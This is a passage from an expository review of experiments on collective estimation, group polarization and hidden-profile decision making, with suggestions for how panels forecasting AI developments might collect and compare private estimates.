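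Without virtual experts, the estimates drew somewhat closer together, but the group's median did not improve significantly. With virtual experts, the median moved towards the truth, and it moved further when there were more of them. People typically moved about a third of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from their own answer to the number they were shown. Confident people started out more accurate and moved less, which helps a group only while they know more than the people whose answers they resist. Moving less served them well when nobody else knew much. But when 80% of the answers came from virtual experts, people who simply adopted the number they were shown ended up almost perfectly accurate, and confident people who ignored it did not get that benefit.

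### Letting people talk

In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015), participants answered questions alone, discussed them freely in an online chatroom, and answered again. Individuals became more accurate, as they had in Zurich, but the effect on the group's average was less clear. When Becker and colleagues reanalysed 309 trials from this experiment, the mean had moved closer to the truth in 55% of them, a result that could be due to chance.

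*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) compared discussion between two people with simply averaging their estimates. When partners first made independent estimates, discussion beat averaging on questions whose answers could lie almost anywhere, because partners caught each other's worst mistakes. On questions whose answers had natural limits, it did about as well as averaging. Pairs who talked without first making independent estimates did much worse on both kinds of question, because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

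One student in the Zurich experiment gave five answers to the same question that were all about a thousand times larger than anyone else's, apparently because the student had confused metres with kilometres. Lorenz and colleagues removed these answers from the data. In a conversation, somebody would probably have asked where the number came from, and might have caught the mistake.

### Numbers against talk

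These experiments used different questions and different people, so they cannot show whether a group does better by exchanging numbers or by talking. Becker and colleagues compared the two directly by recruiting 4,000 people online and putting them into 200 groups of 20. In half the groups, people discussed a question in a chatroom, while in the other half they saw lists of each other's estimates and revised their own four times. All groups had three minutes between the first estimate and the last. The questions included the auction price of a Van Gogh drawing, the money raised by a crowdfunding campaign, and the number of attacks on civilians in Yemen in a year.

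The table shows how often the group's mean moved closer to the truth in this experiment and in the four older ones that Becker and colleagues reanalysed. Following the previous section's rule, the trials are divided by whether most members' first estimates were on the same side of the mean as the true value.

| Trials | Numbers, older data | Talk, older data | Numbers, new experiment | Talk, new experiment |
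|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 55% | 45% | 54% |
| Most members on the true side | 63% | 66% | 49% | 69% |
| Most members on the wrong side | 58% | 36% | 44% | 40% |

In the top row, exchanging numbers did better in the older data and talking did better in the new experiment, though the new figures of 45% and 54% are both so close to half that neither format had a clear overall effect. The lower rows help explain this apparent conflict. In both sets of data, discussion usually improved the mean when most members started on the true side and usually made it worse when they did not. The starting point made little difference to groups that exchanged only numbers.

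Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how people gain influence. People who see only a list of numbers can gain influence by refusing to change their estimates, but they cannot persuade anyone. In a chatroom, one person can sway the rest. Consistent with this, discussion was more likely to improve the mean when the most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the true answer.

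The choice of questions can therefore decide what an experiment finds. In the older data, most members started on the true side in 63% of trials. For the new experiment, Becker and colleagues tested questions beforehand to get a more even mix, and the proportion was 49.5%. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion from four datasets covering 2,885 people. They find that the effect of a centralized network depends on its members' initial estimates as well as its structure.

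The evidence is weaker on which format to choose. When most members of a group started on the wrong side, exchanging numbers outperformed discussion 58% to 36% in the older data, but those figures came from separate experiments with different questions. In the direct comparison, the gap was only 44% to 40%, which could easily be chance. When most members started on the right side, discussion led 69% to 49%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

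The new experiment also casts doubt on the earlier finding that exchanging numbers improves estimates. As expected from the 2017 study, its groups improved when the less accurate members revised more and got worse when those members held to their estimates. But there was no overall gain across the 100 groups. Becker and colleagues say that this could be chance, or that confidence may not have tracked accuracy on some of their questions as it usually does. For instance, someone who feels sure of the price of a Picasso may have no better idea of it than anyone else.

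### Four groups against a crowd

Becker and colleagues suggest splitting a large group into small ones with overlapping membership, to stop any one person from dominating. Navajas, Niella and colleagues had already tried small groups without the overlap in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), and their results are the most favourable to discussion of any in this section.

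Stafford's examples of the Eiffel Tower and the Roman emperors come from this experiment, which the researchers ran from the stage of an event in Buenos Aires. The 5,180 participants first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions alone. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who only wrote down the answers, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again. Many groups were missing answers from at least one member, so the main analysis uses the 280 complete groups, or 1,400 people.

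Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first estimates. They then repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four student groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people's first estimates.

The average of four groups' answers can be more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates only if discussion reduces shared bias. In the earlier example, with a shared bias of 10 and a variance of 900, the crowd's expected squared error never dropped below 100, however many people it included. Suppose that discussion halves the bias to 5 and that the groups' answers have a variance of 240. The expected squared error of four groups' average is then 25 + 240/4, or 85. For a single group's answer it is 265, only slightly better than the 280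 for a plain average of five people's first estimates.

The real data showed a similar pattern. With one or two groups of five, the agreed answers were no more accurate than the average of the members' first estimates, but with three or more groups they were more accurate. Navajas and colleagues also found directly that the agreed answers were less biased than the average of the same people's first estimates. The evidence for this was modest, because a gap at least that large would have appeared about 3% of the time if discussion had made no difference.

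People kept much of the benefit of discussion when they answered alone again. Their individual errors on the discussed questions fell by 31%. Averages of second answers to the undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%, so answering a second time does not explain the benefit. After talking, members of the same group gave more similar answers, while the averages of different groups moved further apart. Averaging second answers from people in different groups therefore produced 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from whole groups. Second answers from just five people, each from a different group, gave a more accurate average than everyone's first estimates.

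The experiment may have measured these effects less precisely than readers might infer from the very small p-values that Navajas and colleagues report for their main results. They calculated many of these p-values from 1,000 random redraws of the same groups, and more redraws would have made them smaller still. The main findings hold for each of the four discussed questions separately, but four questions are a small sample of what a group might discuss. Groups that handed in complete answer sheets may also have been better organised than the rest.

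### Exchanging numbers and exchanging arguments

A minute of discussion could improve a group's estimate in two ways. The group might combine its members' first estimates better than a simple average does, perhaps by dropping the most extreme one or giving more weight to members who seem confident. It might also ignore those estimates and work out a new one.

Navajas and colleagues tested the first possibility by applying seven formulas to the members' first estimates, including the median, an average weighted by confidence, and the answer of the most confident member. The agreed answers were more accurate than those from any of the formulas. The 100 students also rated several descriptions of how they had reached agreement, from 0 to 10. They gave the highest rating, 7.7 on average, to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and the lowest to following the members least willing to change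 their minds. But people may not remember accurately how they reached a decision, or may prefer the more flattering description.

In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) recorded the conversations. Their first study repeated the Buenos Aires procedure with 500 people in groups of four, using text chatrooms. The agreed answers again beat the average of the members' first estimates, with about 39% less error. The most accurate and the most confident people contributed about as many messages as everyone else.

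Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored how far each group had combined its first estimates and how far it had broken the problem into parts. Physicists call the second approach Fermi estimation. A group that doesn't know the height of the Eiffel Tower might reason that it is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that a storey is about 3.5 metres high, which gives around 350 metres. The true height is 324 metres. A group can reach such an answer even if nobody's first estimate was close to it, so the answer can fall outside the range of the first estimates, which the DeGroot model does not allow.

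Groups mostly either haggled over their members' guesses or broke the problem down. Those that broke it down ended up more accurate, although their members' first estimates had been no better than those in other groups. Their conversations were longer, but length by itself did not predict accuracy. The link between breaking the problem down and accuracy was weak. The raters' scores had a correlation of −0.20 with the error and so accounted for only about 4% of its variation. For example, two groups estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. One haggled over its members' guesses, while the other worked from the height of the monument to a number of floors and then to a number of steps per floor. Both groups settled on 250.

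A correlation of this kind can't show that breaking the problem down caused the improvement, so in the second study Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues assigned the method. They told some groups to break the question into parts and others to combine their initial guesses, and the groups told to break it down did better. In the third study, according to ScienceAlert's *The Reason Groups Make Better Decisions Isn't What You Think*, everyone was told to break the problem down, but half worked alone. The method helped groups more than it helped individuals. Together the two studies are good evidence that arguing about the parts of a problem can improve estimates more than pooling guesses does. They do not show that the instruction works better than ordinary conversation, because the comparison groups in the second study were told to combine their guesses and might have reasoned their way to something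 better without that instruction.

Discussion can also help in large groups. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière tested the common worry that a discussion large enough to reach everyone would destroy the diversity and independence on which aggregation relies. They gave problems to 1,958 people, who answered alone and then discussed them in large groups. On logical, mathematical and factual problems, which have correct answers, discussion improved individuals' answers and did not make the aggregated answers worse.

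### Yes-or-no choices

People can move a numerical estimate slightly towards a better answer, but they can only keep or switch a vote. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith tested how this difference affects groups, using a new experiment and data from three older ones. In some groups people saw only each other's votes, and in others they exchanged numerical estimates before voting. Communication tended to enlarge the majority whether or not the majority was right, so groups that started out wrong became more wrong and looked more united. This could happen even when exchanging estimates had made the group's average estimate more accurate, as in the earlier example of the five voters.

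Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, report a different pattern when small groups judged whether politically relevant statements were true. Communication made the groups more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong, and less accurate when they were likely to be right. If communication simply strengthened the majority view, we would expect the opposite.

The two findings may be compatible because people exchanged different things. Someone who sees only votes or numbers can judge a view by little besides how many people hold it. Hearing the reasons may lead someone to abandon a popular mistake, but also to accept a plausible argument against the right answer. Groups that start out mostly right can also lose more accuracy from any disturbance. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

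When a question is about a quantity, it is therefore safer to ask panel members for the quantity itself. A panel that votes on whether AI systems will be able to do most paid work by 2040 may become nearly unanimous because a few members have moved from 2042 to 2039. If the organiser asks for the year instead, he or she will see that those members moved by only three years.

### Trivia, strangers and a few minutes of talk

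Nearly all of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. WBGO (2018) notes that the Buenos Aires results came from only two studies, both limited to general knowledge. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list three studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that replicated the advantage of agreed answers in other contexts. One of these asked lay people to predict facts that nobody yet knew, and the average of two groups' agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones.

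Even so, the questions suited discussion in a way that forecasts about AI may not. Breaking a problem down helps if people know the parts better than the whole. Most adults know roughly how high a storey is, so others will soon object if someone says ten metres. If a panel splits the arrival of some AI capability into the growth of computing power, the pace of new ideas and the speed of adoption, it may know no more about these parts than about the arrival date, and its members could easily agree on wrong estimates for them.

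The participants were mostly students, online workers or members of an audience, and few had any special knowledge of the questions. Lorenz and colleagues chose questions that people would have some idea about but could not answer exactly. Specialists differ from each other much more in what they know, and experiments without them provide little evidence about what happens when one of them speaks.

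The conversations were also very short. Stafford remarks that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything. Becker and colleagues gave their 20-person chatroom groups three minutes, or nine seconds per person. A longer meeting gives members more time to find errors, but it also lets a forceful colleague wear the others down.

Finally, participants had very little at stake. A Zurich student who got every estimate almost exactly right would have earned 42 francs for them. Participants had no published forecasts to defend and would not meet each other at work the next day. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out authority to isolate the effect of the estimates themselves. They note that in a real meeting, a criminologist might claim to know how many victims there were, and the others would have to decide whether to believe him.

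## Experiments on group polarization

In the estimation experiments, researchers could score every group against a known answer. An older line of research measured how discussion shifted groups' opinions and choices, most of which have no known answer. It began with a study of risk-taking.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

In his 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner found that groups accepted more risk than their members had alone. In the usual version of the task, people read about someone who must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that could turn out better, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company. Each person states the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend the risk, then the group discusses the case and agrees on an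 answer.

Social psychologists spent much of the 1960s trying to explain this "risky shift". A practical exercise from the University of Sussex describes an early idea that group members feel less responsible for the outcome, because nobody can blame any one of them if things turn out badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because groups became more cautious on some dilemmas.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the shift did not depend on risk. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students already tended to approve of President de Gaulle and disapprove of Americans, and discussing these subjects strengthened both attitudes. Groups that lean towards risk become riskier in the same way, because discussion strengthens their initial leaning.

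Group polarization is the shift of a group's average, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. The name can mislead because "polarization" usually means two sides moving apart. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, considered the pattern regular enough to call it a law.

*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016) pooled 126 effects from 33 articles and found an overall tendency towards risk, consistent with the risky shift. The tendency varied with the country, whether the decision affected the people making it, how much members saw of each other's preferences, and whether the task itself favoured risk or caution. The effect of the task suggests that the overall tendency may partly reflect which dilemmas researchers chose.

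### The standard design and the size of the shift

In a typical experiment, about four people privately mark their positions on a scale, discuss the issue, and agree on a single position. Researchers then compare the group's position with the average of its members' initial positions. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reviewed ten early studies, all of which found that discussion made positions more extreme. Three of the studies also had people answer twice without discussion, and their positions did not shift. In three others, members answered privately again after the group had agreed, and the shift persisted.

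The table gives some of the averages from the review. The last column divides each shift by the length of the scale.

| Question | Scale | Before | After | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8.0% |
| Participants' own social group | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 4.3% |
| Race relations, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 10.6% |
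| Race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 2.6% |
| Dilemmas where most people favoured risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 12.5% |
| Dilemmas where most people favoured caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3.0% |
| Social issues, most people agreed | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 7.9% |
| Social issues, most people disagreed | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | 2.3% |

The median shift across these and four more pairs of averages in the review is about 5% of the scale, which would be five percentage points on a probability scale. This is only a rough guide, because there were few studies and some researchers picked issues on which opinion leaned clearly one way.

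In at least one of the ten studies, participants estimated the probability of various events, from 0 to 100%, and their estimates also became more extreme after discussion. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarises eleven further experiments, mostly from West Germany, on probability estimates, risk-taking and negotiation.

A group's average can become more extreme without any member becoming more extreme. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If the dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and nobody else moves, the group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0. But the members' average distance from the neutral point falls from 2.5 to 2.0, so they have become more moderate on average. Lamm and colleagues think that this movement of minorities towards majorities accounts for much of the published effect. In the DeGroot model, this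 means that the majority's share of influence is larger than its share of the group. The movement of minorities can't explain the whole effect, because groups also shift when all their members start on the same side.

### Arguments and comparison

According to persuasive-arguments theory, people shift because discussion exposes them to an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose five panellists each know two arguments for a claim and one against it. The argument against is the same for everyone, but the ten arguments in favour are all different. If the panellists share everything they know, each weighs ten arguments against one, and all five become more convinced. Nobody needs to conform for this to happen. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* notes that groups sometimes end up at a position more extreme than any member's first answer. The theory can also explain this result, which the DeGroot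 model can't produce. The theory would predict no shift if everybody already knew all the arguments.

The rival theory, social comparison, holds that people want to be at least as far along as their colleagues in whatever direction the group admires. Someone who thinks of herself as bold may discover in the meeting that others are bolder, and shift to a bolder position. Learning their positions should be enough to move her, even if she hears no arguments.

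When most of a group starts on one side, both theories predict the same shift. Vinokur and Burnstein, in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, therefore ran two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split into two similar-sized factions with opposite views. The factions should move apart if people compare themselves mainly with their own faction, but closer together if arguments matter more, because each faction hears the other's unfamiliar arguments. The factions moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The factions converged less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the other side's arguments.

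The psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments only make shifting easier. Burnstein and Vinokur answered in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. Their position seems too strong. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments and concluded that both mechanisms contribute, though arguments usually have the larger effect. The later meta-analysis also found that shifts in risk-taking depend on how much members see of each other's preferences, which is easier to explain if comparison plays a part.

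Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that people's attitudes also become more extreme as they repeat them during a discussion. A long meeting could therefore make its members' views more extreme even if nobody says anything new.

The arguments in a discussion can favour one side even when the members do not. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. When juries awarded money, their awards were systematically higher than the figure their median juror had favoured before deliberating. They propose that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, the ratings followed the familiar pattern in which high ratings rose and low ratings fell.

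### Social identity

In the 1980s, the social psychologist John Turner and his colleagues proposed a third explanation. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they move towards the position that best represents it, which depends partly on whom the group sees as its rivals. In Turner's theory, this is the position of the member with the highest ratio of average distance from the rivals to average distance from the other members.

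Suppose four people put the probability of some event at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and their rivals all say 20%. The four people's ratios are 1.5, 3.0, 3.75 and 3.0, so the group should move towards 70%, slightly above its average of 65%. If the rivals all say 100% instead, the ratios are 2.5, 3.0, 2.25 and 1.0, and the group should move towards 60%. The same four people with the same arguments should shift in opposite directions depending on which rivals they have in mind, which neither of the other theories predicts.

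The explanation fits poorly with Vinokur and Burnstein's results if the two factions saw each other as rivals, because rivals should have moved apart. But undergraduates who happen to disagree about a topic may not feel that they belong to opposing groups the way members of political parties usually do.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

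Opinions within each city's groups also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that both this loss of variety and the shift itself appeared even in people's anonymous written answers, where they would have had little reason to misstate their views to please their neighbours.

All three explanations predict this result, so the study is better evidence that like-minded people polarize when they talk about politics than of why they do. Each group probably had more arguments for its own side, its members could see how extreme the others' positions were, and liberals and conservatives know who their opponents are on these issues. The sample was also small and came from two cities chosen for their politics.

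### Like-minded groups exchanging numbers

Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found almost the opposite in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019). They asked 1,120 Republicans and Democrats factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), who later reused the data and the title to test language models, describe 12 groups of 35 Republicans and 12 groups of 35 Democrats. Participants gave an estimate, then twice saw the average answer of four people from their own party and revised. They never saw an answer from the other party and could not argue with each other.

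Individual beliefs in these like-minded groups became 35% more accurate, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. The groups' averages improved as well. If like-minded groups always became more biased, these groups should have moved away from the truth. Chuang and colleagues express each group's error as a percentage of the true value and find that it fell by about 33 percentage points on average. They left out extreme answers, such as an unemployment rate above 47%, which made up about 8% of the total.

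The two parties' estimates also moved closer together, although neither party had contact with the other. This can happen because both parties are often wrong in the same direction, so the gap between them can shrink as each moves towards the true value. For example, both overestimated unemployment, but Republicans did so by more.

The estimates most likely improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, which is the explanation Becker gave for his earlier networks. Party loyalty did not prevent this. Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently.

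Participants in the Colorado study talked, largely about what governments ought to do, whereas the partisans in this study exchanged only numbers, on questions with answers in official statistics. Because the studies differ in several ways, we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. The chatroom experiments suggest it was talking, since a group's starting point mattered much more when its members talked than when they exchanged numbers. If the partisans had been able to talk, some of their improvement might have disappeared.

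The kind of answer people exchange may matter too. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* found in an experiment that people judged whether news was true more accurately when they exchanged probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and that the difference between Republicans and Democrats narrowed.

### A shift is not necessarily an error

In group polarization, a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned, and this move may be correct. Suppose five people each think a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Each should now raise their estimate to 67%. If they meet and share their evidence, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, so all five should move from 67% to 97%.

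If all five had instead read the same report, they would again start the meeting at 67%, but nobody would have anything to add, so they should stay there. If they leave at 97%, they have counted one report five times. An observer who saw only the estimates before and after could not tell the two meetings apart.

A group may also hear many new arguments that are not a fair sample, because its members have looked mainly for evidence on one side. The arguments can then be misleading as a whole even if each one is sound. In simulations, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found that agents who cared only about accuracy still polarized. One cause was that the agents, as people often do, trusted sources more when they reported what the agents already believed. The effect grew with the size of the network.

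The two cities in the Colorado study moved further apart, so if an issue has one right answer, at least one city moved away from it. If the answer lies between their first positions, both cities did. If it lies beyond one city's position, the other city did. A single group's shift wouldn't show this. The study can't show which city moved in the wrong direction, because no one knows the right answer on an issue like affirmative action.

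### Predictions for panels on AI

These findings predict that a panel drawn from one camp will move further in the direction it already leans. For an estimate about AI, that direction isn't always obvious. Suppose a panel of worried researchers puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, while most other experts say about 5%. The panel leans towards "no" if the neutral point is 50%, so its estimate should fall, but it leans towards "yes" if the neutral point is the view of other experts, so its estimate should rise. The second reading seems better, because the arguments that set these researchers apart are arguments for danger, and the people they would see as rivals are less worried. By the same reasoning, a panel of sceptics should end up below its initial average.

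A panel from a single field may shift its views less than one would expect from its uniformity. Close colleagues have often heard one another's arguments already, so repeating them should change little apart from the effect that Brauer describes. The largest shift should occur among people who reached the same conclusion from different fields, since each has arguments that are new to the others. That shift is also more likely to be justified, as long as the arguments are sound and their sources are independent.

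The theories make different predictions for a panel split evenly between two camps. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the camps will converge, as the students Vinokur and Burnstein studied did, though less if they have already debated each other for years. Social comparison and social identity theories predict that the camps will move apart, at least when members see the panel as a contest between sides.

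The panel's overall average does not show whether the camps converged or separated. If two equal-sized camps start at averages of 10% and 50%, the panel averages 30%, and it still does if they converge to 20% and 40% or separate to 5% and 55%. An organiser should therefore collect private estimates before and after the discussion and check whether the gap between the camps' averages has narrowed or widened. A one-camp panel has no gap to measure, but the organiser can ask members to list their arguments before they meet. If the members who hear the most unfamiliar arguments move furthest, arguments probably caused the shift. A similar shift in a panel whose members see only each other's estimates would suggest that they moved because they compared their estimates with others'.

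## Experiments on information that only one member holds

Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that people in a discussion tell each other what they know. Groups should then do especially well when each member holds a few facts that nobody else has. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this with an imaginary student election in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, and most groups chose the wrong candidate.

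Information is shared if all members knew it before the discussion and unshared if only one did. In a hidden profile, the shared information favours a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling their unshared information.

### The student election

Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts, such as his grades and his views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated these facts beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts and four negative ones, while B and C each had four positive and four negative. A was the best choice only in the sense that these facts favoured him.

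In some groups, every member read all 16 facts about each candidate. In the rest, each member read only ten facts about each candidate, but the group together still had all 16. Every member of these groups read A's four negative facts but only two of his eight positive ones. In the groups that Stasser and Titus wanted to lean towards B, every member read all of B's positive facts but only one of his negative facts, with each member reading a different one.

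| Candidate | Facts held by the whole group | Facts read by each member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

In other groups, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to bring out more of the unshared facts. They warned all participants that others in their group might have different information, and collected the descriptions before the discussion, so people had to rely on memory.

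| What members read | Preferred A before | Preferred A after | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Facts favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Facts favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only 18% of the groups with a hidden profile chose A. They would have done better choosing at random, which would have picked him a third of the time. Discussion strengthened whatever preference the facts had created. In the groups meant to lean towards B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after it.

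The candidate with the most initial support nearly always won. When three or four members agreed at the start, their candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. Seven groups with a hidden profile chose A, but in all seven at least two members already preferred him before the discussion. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help groups choose A.

Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus also asked people to write down what they remembered. Members of the hidden-profile groups remembered more positive facts about the winner afterward, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more negative facts about him, although other members could have told them several.

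### The sampling model

Stasser and Titus explain this result partly by chance. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that several people know has more opportunities to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, and k people know it, the probability that somebody mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each member independently has a probability p = 0.3 of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.30. This gap exists even if nobody finds shared facts more interesting. In a group of twelve, the probability rises to 0.99 for the shared fact and stays at 0.30 for the unshared one.

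We can use the model to see why A lost. Suppose a member of a group leaning towards B counts every fact once, whether she read it or heard it in discussion, so hearing a shared fact again makes no difference. On the facts she has read, A scores −2 (two positive minus four negative) and B scores +3. Her colleagues know six more positive facts about A and three more negative facts about B. If they mention 30% of these, A rises on average to −0.2 and B falls to +2.1, so she still prefers B. She would switch to A only if they mentioned more than five-ninths (about 56%) of their unshared facts.

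In the second part of the model, people are more likely to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, because these facts come to mind more easily and because people in a debate expect each other to argue for their own choice. In a hidden profile, this makes members even less likely to mention the facts the group needs.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recorded how many facts came up when groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The groups with a hidden profile mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. If each member had independently mentioned each fact they knew with probability 0.55, about 91% of the shared facts would have come up. The gap between shared and unshared facts was therefore smaller than the simple formula implies, perhaps because some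 facts strike nobody as worth mentioning.

More surprisingly, the 55% of unshared facts that groups mentioned on average should have been enough to identify the best candidate. That candidate had seven positive facts and three negative ones, and each rival had four positive and six negative. Each member had read three positive and three negative facts about the best candidate, and four positive and two negative facts about each rival. Someone who counted every fact once would switch to the best candidate after hearing just over a quarter of their colleagues' unshared facts. After hearing 55%, their average score (positive facts minus negative ones) would be +2.2 for the best candidate and −0.2 for each rival. Yet only 40 of the 116 groups chose the best candidate. Some groups mentioned much less than the average, but many people seem to have heard the facts they needed and not changed their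 minds.

### Judging new facts by an old preference

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, removed the discussion to test whether people who form a preference from partial information are less likely to find the best option. Their participants chose one of three applicants for a professorship using three lists of facts, each of which favoured the wrong applicant when read alone. Some people read one list, stated a preference and then received the other two. Others received all three lists together. Of those who stated a preference first, 25% found the best applicant, compared with 78% of those who received all the lists together.

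Earlier experiments by Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt suggest why. People rated facts that supported their first preference as higher in quality than facts that contradicted it. This need not be deliberate. People may examine an unwelcome fact more closely than one that fits what they already think, and so find more wrong with it.

Faulmüller and colleagues also calculated how much this effect alone would reduce a group's accuracy. If each member has a 25% chance of reaching the right answer after hearing everything, a group of three that decides by majority will be right 16% of the time. If a single correct member can always persuade the others, the figure is 58%. Of the 15 real groups in the experiment, one chose the best applicant, which is far below 58% but close enough to 16% for chance to explain the difference. First preferences may therefore account for nearly all the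 failure in groups that simply vote, while in groups that could recognise a good argument, problems in the discussion also contribute. The samples were small, with 16 people in the condition that produced the 25%.

This finding seems to conflict with the usual advice to collect independent estimates before anyone talks. But in the study of pairs by Minson and colleagues, people who talked before making their own estimates did much worse. The advice may still be sound for numerical estimates, because people can adjust a number a little with each new fact, whereas changing a choice between candidates means switching entirely. An organiser could also circulate the members' facts before asking for estimates. The estimates would then be independent of other people's opinions, and nobody would be tied to a view formed on a fraction of the evidence.

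### Confirmation and repetition

Another advantage of shared facts is that colleagues can confirm them, which psychologists call social validation. Several experiments have found that people consider a fact more accurate and relevant when someone else in the group also knows it. Such confirmation adds little evidence if both people learned the fact from the same source.

In another experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether first preferences or colleagues' confirmation of facts influenced people's choices more. Participants read facts favouring applicant C, then a transcript of a fictitious discussion in which colleagues confirmed facts favouring B. The full set of facts favoured A. Most participants (58%) stayed with C, while 23% chose A and 19% chose B, so their first preferences mattered more than what their colleagues confirmed.

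People can also mistake repetition for evidence. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) asked people to listen to recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat and then rate them. There was no group, and everyone heard all the facts, but the speakers repeated some facts in slightly different words. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

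| Applicant | Different facts (positive, negative) | Statements heard (positive, negative) | Rating without repetition | Rating with repetition | Rating with repetition and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 46 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 3, 3 | 7, 3 | 46 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 59 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 6, 2 | 6, 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

D scored 14 points more than B without repetition, but B scored slightly higher with it. Fiedler and colleagues had told some listeners beforehand not to let repetitions affect their ratings, but these listeners rated B even higher. Different speakers repeated the facts, which listeners might have taken as independent confirmation, but the bias also appeared in a follow-up in which the same speaker repeated them. Fiedler and colleagues argue that people cannot decide to stop learning from repetition. If they are right, a chair who asks panellists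 not to count the same report five times will achieve little.

### Bargaining before the facts are out

Groups may hardly discuss the facts at all. The psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie argued in 1993 that members often use the discussion to negotiate between the preferences they arrived with. In an extreme case, the members of one pilot-selection group announced their preferences, found that they agreed, and finished without mentioning a single fact.

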